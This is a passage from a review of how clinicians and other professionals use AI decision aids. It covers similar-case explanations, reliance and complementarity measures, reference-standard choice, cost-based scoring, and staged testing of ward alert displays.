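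*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* reports that three radiologists diagnosed lung disease correctly in 53.6% of readings with the image retrieval software and 35.7% without it. The comparison used only 14 patients, and the researchers call the difference a trend. With the software, the radiologists spent less time reading the images (54 seconds instead of 104) but more time looking things up (81 seconds instead of 31), so it seems to have saved no time overall.

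An Italian experiment comes closer to testing the effect of similar cases alone. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. For each X-ray, they gave a diagnosis, saw three similar X-rays with their correct diagnoses, and then gave a final answer. Two of the three similar X-rays had the same diagnosis as the doctor's first answer, and the third had the opposite one. The system gave no verdict or probability.

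Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the change was not statistically significant. Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

The abstract mentions increased confidence, but the average increase was not statistically significant either. Confidence stayed the same in about half of the decisions. Among the rest, it rose in 66% and fell in 34%, a significant difference. The display may have contributed to the rise, because it showed every doctor two cases that matched their diagnosis and only one that didn't. A doctor who had wrongly diagnosed a fracture would see two real fractures that looked similar. The experiment didn't test other mixes of cases, so this explanation remains a guess.

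Users' opinions of a display are evidently a poor measure of whether it helps them. The residents found the cases more useful than the specialists did, but none of the six residents became more accurate, while six of the ten specialists did. The residents may have had less room to improve, because they started with an accuracy of 83%, compared with 76% for the specialists.

### Examples that expose the machine's mistakes

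People can also use similar cases to recognize when not to trust a prediction. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with 26 people, most of whom knew a lot about machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI prediction. For eight of these, the screen showed how much each feature or word had influenced the AI. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar training cases, along with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers.

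| Task | No AI | AI with feature explanations | AI with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Both kinds of explanation tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants did worse with feature explanations than they had alone, but about as well with examples. There is a possible reason in the published counts, which cover all 78 decisions that participants made with examples when the AI was wrong.

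| The AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 87% |
| One wrong | 22 | 23% |
| Both right | 33 | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about the current case, participants usually overruled it if it had also been wrong about both similar cases. One mistake wasn't enough to make them do this, and if the AI had been right about both, they usually accepted its wrong answer. When the AI was right about the current case, it had never been wrong about both similar cases, so two past mistakes never gave a false alarm.

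With examples, participants were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, because the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases in the experiment. Chen and colleagues had deliberately included extra cases that it got wrong. Its normal accuracy was 80.8% on income and 75.4% on professions. If the AI had been right that often, and participants had responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the AI alone.

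The experiment suggests that examples cause less over-reliance than feature explanations do, though the researchers call their numerical results exploratory. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether examples reduce over-reliance compared with a plain prediction.

Other experiments have found that examples increase over-reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, people followed it more often with examples than with explanations based on features or rules. Dodge quotes a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples seemed to persuade people to follow even incorrect advice.

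The choice of examples could explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did not improve decisions more than feature explanations did. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so users never saw it fail on similar cases. A hospital that wants nurses to notice bad predictions should therefore show both the model's prediction and the actual outcome for each past patient.

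### Fraud and intrusion alerts

Weerts and colleagues built their bank system for analysts who check fraud alerts. It plots the current payment and similar past payments as dots on a chart. More similar payments are closer together, and the colour of each past payment shows whether it was really fraudulent. If many of the nearest dots are false alerts, the current alert deserves less trust. The analyst chooses how many past payments to see.

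Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, tried the system and found it useful and easy to use, but the researchers didn't measure whether they made better decisions with it. The researchers simulated users whose suspicion depended on the share of fraud among the neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more. On the bank's data, these simulated users ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence did, but typically only with about 20 neighbours or more. On a dataset about income, they mostly did worse than the model. Simulated users who ignored how similar each neighbour was did worst on every dataset. Real analysts may weigh neighbours less consistently than the simulated users did.

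*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a security tool that compares the current case with a summary of past data instead of individual past cases. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified possible attacks on a computer network. For each feature of an alert, such as the number of data packets, the screen showed the mean, median and most common value in past data. When participants saw every feature, they classified 65.4% of alerts correctly and took 187 seconds per alert. When the tool selected the relevant features for them, they classified 86.5% correctly and took 142 seconds.

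The summaries of past data seem to have been on screen in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. Participants probably improved because they had fewer irrelevant features to read. Each condition had only four alerts per person. In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, and their accuracy was again 65.4%. That condition always came last, so fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

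Summaries are quick to read but can describe a case that never occurred. If half of past attacks sent 10 packets and half sent 1,000, the average is 505, and a new attack of either kind would look unusual beside that average. Individual cases, or a small chart of how the values are spread, would show both groups.

### How people compare cases

When Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, the participants judged whether a similar case really resembled the current one, using the features they considered important. They also considered what the differences implied. For example, one participant reasoned that a person who resembled a high earner and worked longer hours probably earned a lot too.

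People sometimes learned to notice something new by comparing cases. One participant correctly overruled the AI when it classified a professor as a teacher, after seeing that the biography and both examples mentioned sophisticated art venues and that both examples described professors. Feature explanations seldom helped in this way. Some participants said the highlighted words made them skim the biography, whereas with examples they could read the current case first and form their own view.

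Similar past cases can mislead a doctor when they look like the current one but differ in the detail that matters. Cabitza and colleagues describe a spinal X-ray with a fracture that is hard to see. The most similar X-rays in the library showed no fracture, which could have reassured a doctor who had been right to worry. Another patient had no fracture, but the closest match did, which could have led to an unnecessary scan. Similar cases help least with patients like these, for whom doctors most want help.

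Software can also retrieve images that people don't find similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the five chest scans that the software ranked closest to each of 50 scans. One radiologist found 76% of the retrieved scans similar, and the other found 53% similar.

Training the software to judge similarity more the way doctors do may help. Tang and colleagues showed five neurology specialists 100 EEGs, each with four possible matches. The specialists ranked the new system's match first 47% of the time. An earlier version of the model, without nearest-neighbour search, compared EEGs with learned prototypes. Its match ranked first only 5% of the time, less often than a random recording with the same label (10%). A prototype can represent its class well without looking much like the case on the screen. The study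 didn't test whether better matches lead to better diagnoses.

Showing the full past case lets users judge for themselves how well it matches the current one. They would probably dislike a bare similarity score of 0.911, just as the Navy's officers disliked the coloured squares.

### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge argues that designers should generally avoid explaining predictions with past cases. He had built such explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each gave the share of past defendants with identical features who had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these past defendants had the outcome that the model predicted. The screen could therefore show that a defendant was likely to reoffend, alongside a figure showing that most defendants with the same features had not. Dodge calls this a self-refuting explanation.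 It happens because the model doesn't make its predictions by counting matching defendants.

He also objects that people dislike these explanations. In his study and an earlier one by Binns and colleagues, people considered decisions less fair when the explanation relied on past cases. One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom just over half had reoffended. The complaint was sound, because if 12 of the 22 reoffended, the 95% confidence interval for the reoffending rate runs from 32% to 76%.

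He also objects that the same small distance between two cases can be harmless in one part of the data but change the decision in another. His last objection is that displaying past cases requires access to the training data and permission to show it, and even an anonymised record may identify someone through an unusual combination of details.

People don't always dislike explanations that use past cases. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, asked 89 people to rate explanations of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Every version that used a past case had an average rating above the middle of the scale. The paper also cites a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which people found cases much more convincing than rules. Studies may disagree because they ask about different kinds of judgement. People may think it unfair to judge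 a defendant by what strangers did, but not mind using past drinkers to estimate someone's blood alcohol.

Neither side's ratings show whether people make better decisions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, seven of the 11 participants who preferred feature explanations had done better with examples. According to a survey that Dodge quotes, fewer than five of 1,102 papers on explaining predictions with examples had adequately tested whether the examples helped users.

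The objection about self-refuting explanations applies when an explanation is meant to justify a decision to the person it affects, but the contradiction is useful to a nurse or analyst deciding whether to trust a prediction. If, after correcting for the base rate, most similar patients did not deteriorate, the nurse has a reason to look more closely before acting on the alert. Chen and colleagues found the clearest benefit when the examples gave people grounds to doubt the AI.

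Dodge accepts that case-based explanations are sound for models that actually decide by nearest neighbours, as Tang and colleagues' system does, but he points out that developers seldom use such models. They can be accurate, though. On the epilepsy data, Tang and colleagues' system was right 81% of the time, compared with 77% for the conventional neural network it was based on.

Privacy is easier to protect when a case library stores little personal detail. *Aletheia* stores only symptoms, their duration, sex and an age range, so a stolen laptop would reveal little about anyone. A library of full hospital records would need much stricter controls. The objection about distance has no general answer, so each hospital has to check with its own clinicians whether the cases its software retrieves are similar in ways that matter.

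### How many cases to show

A display could show two to five similar cases in detail, for comparison, and give the outcome rate among a larger group, such as "8 of the 100 most similar patients deteriorated". Five cases are too few to estimate a risk, and nobody can read 100 patient records during a shift. The rate should come from past cases with the same mix of patients as the ward, or be corrected for the difference.

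Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but brings in patients who are less similar. In a small library, the hundredth neighbour may have little in common with the current patient. In simulations by Weerts and colleagues, about 20 neighbours were enough for the fraud dataset, but only a narrow range of neighbour counts worked for the income dataset, so a suitable range should probably be found separately for each dataset.

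### Whether to include contrary outcomes

If a display shows only cases that agree with the prediction, users can't see whether equally similar patients had a different outcome. But Gates and colleagues found that adding the most similar case with the opposite outcome lowered ratings of how good, convincing and trustworthy the explanations were. About half of the predictions in that experiment were wrong, though, so the drop in trust may have been an improvement.

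Contrary cases can also mislead. Showing one patient who deteriorated beside one who didn't makes the two outcomes look equally likely, even if the software searched through 60 stable patients to find the one who deteriorated. The display should therefore show how similar each case is to the current one and how far down the list of matches it came. Choosing cases by a fixed rule is also safer than giving each user more cases that support their first answer.

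### Whether to hide the machine's verdict

Showing cases without a verdict makes the user interpret them, which Cabitza and colleagues hope will limit over-reliance and protect doctors' skills. Their experiment didn't test either effect. The orthopaedists rarely changed their minds, so the cases did little harm but also corrected few mistakes. The gain was much larger in the EEG experiment, where users saw the verdict. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the orthopaedists were specialists and residents who were already right 79% of the time.

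Hiding the model's prediction can be hard in practice. If all five neighbours had fractures, the doctor can guess the prediction, and in Tang and colleagues' system the prediction is the average of the ten labels. An alert also reveals that the model has classed the patient as at risk, so hiding the prediction suits second opinions on scans better than urgent monitoring. If a ward withholds the percentage after an alert until the nurse has entered her own assessment, it could meanwhile show her similar patients with a mix of outcomes.

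## Measuring whether a display improves decisions

Some of the experiments with similar cases found that users liked a display even though it did little to improve their decisions. Hospitals usually also know how accurate the model is, how far staff trust it and how many alerts they accept, but none of these measures is enough on its own to show whether the display helps.

### Why the usual measures fall short

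Model accuracy leaves out the person, who may act differently on the same risk score depending on how it is displayed.

Trust surveys measure the person, but people who trust an AI more can accept more of its bad advice as well as its good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose invented patients with advice from a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each case. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

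How much people say they rely on an AI is also only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.43 between the two. Greater satisfaction can even accompany worse decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals, with help from a simulated AI. People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it often, did worse on the meals it got wrong.

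Acceptance rates, like override rates, don't separate good decisions from bad ones. Suppose two nurses each receive 100 alerts, half of them real, and each acts on 50. One acts on all the real alerts, and the other picks at random and acts on 25 real ones and 25 false ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight reported how often users switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the users were right to do so.

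### Person alone, machine alone and both together

A proper test needs three results on the same cases: the person alone, the machine alone, and the person using the machine's display. Comparing the person's results with and without the display shows whether it helps them. Comparing their aided results with the machine's shows whether their judgement adds anything.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27).

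The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding the person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same interface:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
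| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two scores is partly due to luck and the combination has only one score.

Newer results for generative AI look similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, so the rest, more than 90% of the total, can't show whether the person contributed anything. The team checked only 30 papers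 by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain. Results also varied so much between studies that the average poorly predicts the effect in any one ward.

Medical studies often report only how clinicians with AI compare with clinicians without it. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies in which clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% and 87%. These figures don't show whether the AI alone would have done better than clinicians using it.

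A hospital still needs a nurse to examine and treat the patient, so it should decide whether to install the display by comparing nurses' decisions with and without it. Comparing the decisions of nurses who use the display with those of the machine alone can show whether some steps, such as ordering another set of vital signs, would go better without waiting for approval.

### Two reliance rates

If people answer before they see the advice and can change their answer afterwards, researchers can calculate two rates:

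- Adoption of correct advice: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which the person switched to the machine's answer.
- Resistance to incorrect advice: of the cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

Ideally both rates would be 100%. They are g and 1 − w in the accuracy formula given earlier. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the machine agree from the start because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine.

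*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts every combination of right and wrong answers in seven clinical studies. In three of them, clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone. The last two columns below give the reliance rates that these counts imply for four of the studies.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
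|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The reliance rates don't predict which combinations succeed. Clinicians in the colitis study adopted no more good advice than those in the small-bowel study and resisted less bad advice, yet only the colitis clinicians did better with the AI than both they and the AI did alone. They were more accurate than the AI to start with, so they were more often right to overrule it. They also reached the right answer in 52 cases where both their first answer and the AI had been wrong, and the wrong answer in only 15 cases where both had been right.

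Campagner and colleagues prove a rule for people who change their answer only when the machine disagrees. With the machine's advice, people are more accurate than the machine alone if they overrule it correctly more often than mistakenly. They are more accurate than they would be without the advice if it leads them to correct more errors than it causes. Both conditions must hold for advised people to be more accurate than both the machine and unaided people.

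In the four studies where the combination failed, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who resisted 85% to 91% of its incorrect advice but adopted only 16% to 41% of its correct advice. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by sticking to wrong answers, so a display that made them more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy further. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the pattern a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong AI can make people stop correcting it, but the counts suggest a different explanation.

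### What average accuracy hides

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a language-model tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

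The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of cases (110 of 171) and resisted incorrect advice in 64.6% (31 of 48). The published counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had always followed its advice.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of resistance because so few decisions test it. In only 48 of the 736 decisions was the physician right and the tool wrong. If the physicians had given up their right answers in all 48, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly eight points, to 78.4%.

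The citations affected the two rates in opposite ways:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians didn't reliably distinguish passages that established the answer from passages that were only about the right disease. But the figures for resistance come from very few decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians may have found citations convincing on questions where they were already unsure. The experiment also had no group without citations, so it can't show how much the citations reduced resistance.

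Other experiments have found similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw examples accepted more correct advice but also more incorrect advice. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people chose the right ingredient 42% of the time without AI and 56% of the time with an AI that immediately showed its suggestion and explanation. On the meals that the AI got wrong, they chose correctly 49% of the time without it and 8% with it. Making people answer first, wait or ask for the suggestion raised accuracy on these meals from 8% to 27%, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57%, so the average alone would not have shown the improvement.

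### Who decides what the right answer was

All these measures depend on a reference standard, the answers researchers treat as correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of standard matters. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without. The researchers scored the same answers against the labels in a public image collection and against the verdicts of a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology trainees. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to judge.

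| Standard | Students alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Panel, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

The students did significantly better with the AI than without it when scored against the original labels, but worse than the AI alone. When scored against the panel's verdicts, students using the AI did slightly better than either the students or the AI alone, but their gain from the AI was no longer significant in the main analysis. Most of the gain under the original labels came from the 23 ambiguous images. The classifier was trained on labels from the same collection, so it may have led the students to follow the collection's conventions on images that experts couldn't settle.

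Measured over-reliance changed too. Baltay and colleagues define it as the share of all AI-assisted answers in which a student finally agreed with a wrong classifier, even if the student had been wrong from the start, so it is not simply 100% minus the resistance rate. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts.

| Images and labels | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| All 50 images, original labels | 15.6% |
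| 27 clear images, original labels | 11.4% |
| 27 clear images, panel's labels | 7.8% |
| All 50 images, panel's labels, ambiguous ones counted as healthy | 13.9% |
| All 50 images, panel's labels, ambiguous ones counted as arthritis | 20.9% |

Over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8%, but 4.2 percentage points of that fall came from leaving out the ambiguous images. The other 3.6 points came from new labels on five images. If the ambiguous images stay in, over-reliance can be higher than under the original labels.

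The panel may not be closer to the truth. Before discussing the images, its members agreed only modestly on which knees had arthritis (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students were also beginners, and there were only 27 images. But the problem applies to experts too, and a hospital should check whether its conclusion holds under every reasonable way of scoring the doubtful cases.

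### Whether reliance rates fit clinical work

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that reliance rates, even when measured well, are poorly suited to real clinical decisions. They give four reasons against judging tools mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, which an experiment can't record if it only lets them accept or reject the advice. Penda Health's clinical officers followed most red alerts only in part. An experiment may also give the AI an unrealistic role. A doctor who studies advice carefully in a laboratory might find it useless on a ward if it appears after she has placed the order. The AI's task may be only a small part of the clinician's goal, so a wrong diagnosis from the AI could still prompt a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also find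 uses that the designers didn't plan, such as justifying a decision to colleagues with the AI's explanation.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest first deciding which behaviour matters, then making the test as realistic as possible. Radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they do for real patients, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Researchers could also measure whether clinicians achieve their wider goals, and simulate conversations with patients or within a care team. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure reliance where it fits the task, but they wouldn't assume that results for an AI that gives second opinions also apply to an alert system.

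Their position paper doesn't test these proposals. Its criticism is especially relevant to monitoring, where staff usually respond to an alert by checking on the patient. A nurse who examines a patient after a false alert hasn't accepted a wrong diagnosis, and she may find something else that needs treatment. Most experiments also use participants unlike the people who will use the tools. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used people without relevant expertise.

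### Scoring decisions by their costs

Decision theory can answer part of this criticism by scoring people's decisions on their consequences. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare those scores with two standards. The baseline is the score from always following the person's first answer or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers in each case, using all the available information. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, even an ideal decision-maker could gain almost nothing by choosing case by case.

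The method also separates two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the doctor follows the AI in 70 when the ideal number is 60. Reliance loss is what even an ideal decision-maker would lose if made to follow the AI in 70 cases. Discrimination loss is the doctor's further loss from choosing the wrong 70. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but the resulting loss was small, and much smaller than the loss from following it on the wrong questions.

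Using ordinary reliance rates also means judging decisions with hindsight. In the study of 46 physicians, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was initially right in 219 decisions. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 where the physician thought a citation supported it, and in 50 of the 75 where the physician thought none did. Someone with no other information should have followed CORA in both situations, and would have been right 171 times, compared with the physicians' 141. Giving up a right answer after reading a convincing citation was therefore often a reasonable choice that turned out to be wrong. This does not excuse misleading citations, but it suggests that simply telling the physicians to resist CORA more would have been poor advice.

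*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information an AI could add to what people already use in their decisions. Even an accurate risk score adds nothing if it only repeats what a nurse has already noticed. In the paper's experiment, people's decisions improved more with an AI that could add more information.

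Cost-based scoring requires someone to state the costs, and the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The scoring can cover responses such as ordering a test, as well as acceptance and rejection. But it leaves out benefits that nobody thought to include, such as a clearer conversation with a patient's family.

Accuracy and cost can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example. Nurses assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate, and a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless check. A new display marks 700 patients as low risk, of whom 14 will deteriorate; 200 as medium risk, of whom 26 will; and 100 as high risk, of whom 60 will.

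| | Missed | Needless checks | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses without the display | 20 | 180 | 80% | 580 |
| Nurses with the display | 30 | 90 | 88% | 690 |
| Checking everyone marked medium or high | 14 | 214 | 77% | 494 |

With the display, the nurses make 90 fewer needless checks but miss ten more patients. Accuracy rises by eight points, but total harm also rises because a miss is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless check. The extra misses add 200 units of harm, and the saved checks remove only 90. The display would reduce total harm only if a miss were less than nine times as bad as a needless check. In signal detection terms, the nurses are slightly better at distinguishing patients who need a check from those who don't (d' rises from 1.68 to 1.81), but more reluctant to act (c rises from 0 to 0.38).

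The nurses are treating "medium" as fairly safe, although 13% of those patients deteriorate. With these costs, a check is worthwhile above a risk of about 5%, so the nurses should check all the medium-risk patients. Doing so gives the lowest accuracy in the table but also the lowest cost, and nurses who added their own knowledge of the patients might do better. The hospital could start by replacing the word "medium" with "13 in 100 deteriorate", which doesn't require a better model.

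## Testing displays in simulation and in daily use

A hospital that tests a display in stages can catch a fault, such as a misleading "medium" label, before it harms patients. Simulated cases show how people respond to the display, and a silent run shows how well the model works on the hospital's own patients. A small pilot then reveals practical problems, and a randomised trial can show whether patients benefit. The hospital has to keep checking the display after launch because its staff, patients and software change.

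### From simulated cases to daily use

In a simulation, the testers know the right answers and control when the machine is wrong. They should include wrong output deliberately, because a random sample of cases may contain very little of it. In the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28. If a tool makes a badly misleading prediction in 5% of cases, a nurse who worked through 28 random cases would have a 24% chance of never seeing one. Some predictions in the Ohio State experiment were badly wrong, which allowed it to show how much misleading percentages can harm judgement.

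A hospital's own test should include needless alerts, deteriorations that the tool misses and confident predictions that are wrong. The hospital should report the results for each kind of case separately. Errors will be much more common in the test than on the ward, so an average across all cases would exaggerate their effect.

Simulations are a poor test of alert fatigue. A nurse using the invented hospital tool described earlier would receive 108 alerts a year while also looking after patients. Few simulations last long enough to reproduce these conditions, yet about three-quarters of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

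In a silent run, the model scores real patients but nobody on the ward sees the output. The hospital can measure how many alerts there would be, how many would be correct and whether the probabilities are well calibrated. These figures are easier to interpret than figures from live use, because a hidden alert can't change the patient's care. The hospital can also check how often staff had already acted before the alert would have sounded.

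The length of a silent run depends on how precise the figures need to be. To estimate a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 8% to within two percentage points, the hospital needs

1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² ≈ 707 alerts.

The invented tool would produce that many in about 11 weeks on a service with 84 patients. Only about 65 deteriorations would occur in that time, so the estimate of the tool's 90% sensitivity would still be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The run should be longer, because several alerts may concern the same patient and so provide less information than independent ones.

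A pilot tests the display with a few users. It can reveal faults that neither earlier stage would, such as Penda Health's loop of pop-ups, but it is usually too small to show an effect on deaths. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* that detecting a 20% reduction in deaths from continuous monitoring of vital signs would take 8,262 patients, while the comparable trials so far had 927 in total. In two of the pilot trials they reviewed, so many patients stopped the monitoring or otherwise departed from the plan that the results were at high risk of bias.

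After launch, a hospital can track alerts, responses and outcomes, but simply comparing patients with and without alerts is misleading because those with alerts are sicker. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies a better method, regression discontinuity, to the Epic Deterioration Index. The method compares patients just above the alert cut-off with patients just below it, who are about equally ill but don't trigger the alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the cut-off, the alert is probably the reason. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the cut-off, so it doesn't show whether alerts help patients with the highest scores.

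### How an alert's effect changes with use

A nurse may respond differently to her hundredth alert than to her first. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that account for this. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome at a given time, where higher is better. "Past" is 1 if the clinician had the tool for every earlier decision and 0 if they had it for none. "Now" is 1 if they have it for the current decision and 0 otherwise.

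- **Global effect** = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). This compares always having the tool with never having it.
- **Immediate effect** = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is the effect of getting the tool for the first time.
- **Habituation effect** = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). This compares long-term users with first-time users.
- **Skilling effect** = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). This compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

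The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. For example, if a hospital has used an alert for six months and measures how many deteriorating patients receive treatment within an hour, the alert's effect on that number includes both.

| Clinician's earlier experience | Alert now? | Treated within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Never had alerts | No | 60% |
| Never had alerts | Yes | 72% |
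| Always had alerts | Yes | 60% |
| Always had alerts | No | 55% |

The immediate effect is +12 percentage points and the habituation effect is −12, so the global effect is zero. The alert helps people who are new to it, and the hospital might be able to preserve that benefit, but a trial that measured only the global effect would make the alert look useless. The skilling effect is −5 points, so if the hospital turned the alert off, its staff would initially do worse than if they had never had it.

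These figures don't explain why the benefit disappeared. Staff may have started to ignore the alerts, or come to depend on them and stopped checking patients who hadn't triggered one. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing staff to find out. They also describe the opposite pattern, in which a tool does harm at first but helps once people have learned to use it. In that case, staff should practise on realistic cases before using the tool on patients.

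An alert's benefit can fade for reasons other than habituation. Suppose the alert's global effect was 12 points at launch and is zero six months later. If people who first receive the alert in the sixth month still gain 12 points, habituation explains the whole decline. If they gain only two, something else caused the other ten points of the decline. Perhaps the ward has hired more nurses, who notice most deteriorations without the alert. Retraining staff to pay attention to alerts would then achieve little.

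Only 51 of the 274 trials (19%) examined whether the tool's effect changed with use or persisted after people lost access to it, although every trial included someone who used the tool more than once. The count is approximate because an AI research tool, Elicit, selected the papers and extracted the data, and one researcher checked its work. She changed 36 of its entries on this question, more often because it had missed a relevant analysis than because it had wrongly reported one.

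### Three ways to randomise a trial

Some trials randomise each decision, so a clinician has the tool for some patients and not others. Clinicians therefore use the tool less than they would in daily practice, and they may carry habits from assisted decisions over to unassisted ones.

In the example above, suppose clinicians see the alert for a random half of their patients, and that half the exposure has half the effect on their habits. They would treat 66% of patients on time with the alert and 57.5% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 8.5 points, although using the alert for everyone would have no effect. This happens because the clinicians are less fatigued than they would be in full use, and the comparison patients do worse than they would if their clinicians had never had the alert.

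Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of the first of these errors in a simple model of alert fatigue, in which people agree with the tool less after it gives them wrong advice. The model has no skilling effect. After many decisions, a trial that randomises each decision overestimates the global effect by

(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × (1 − m) × b.

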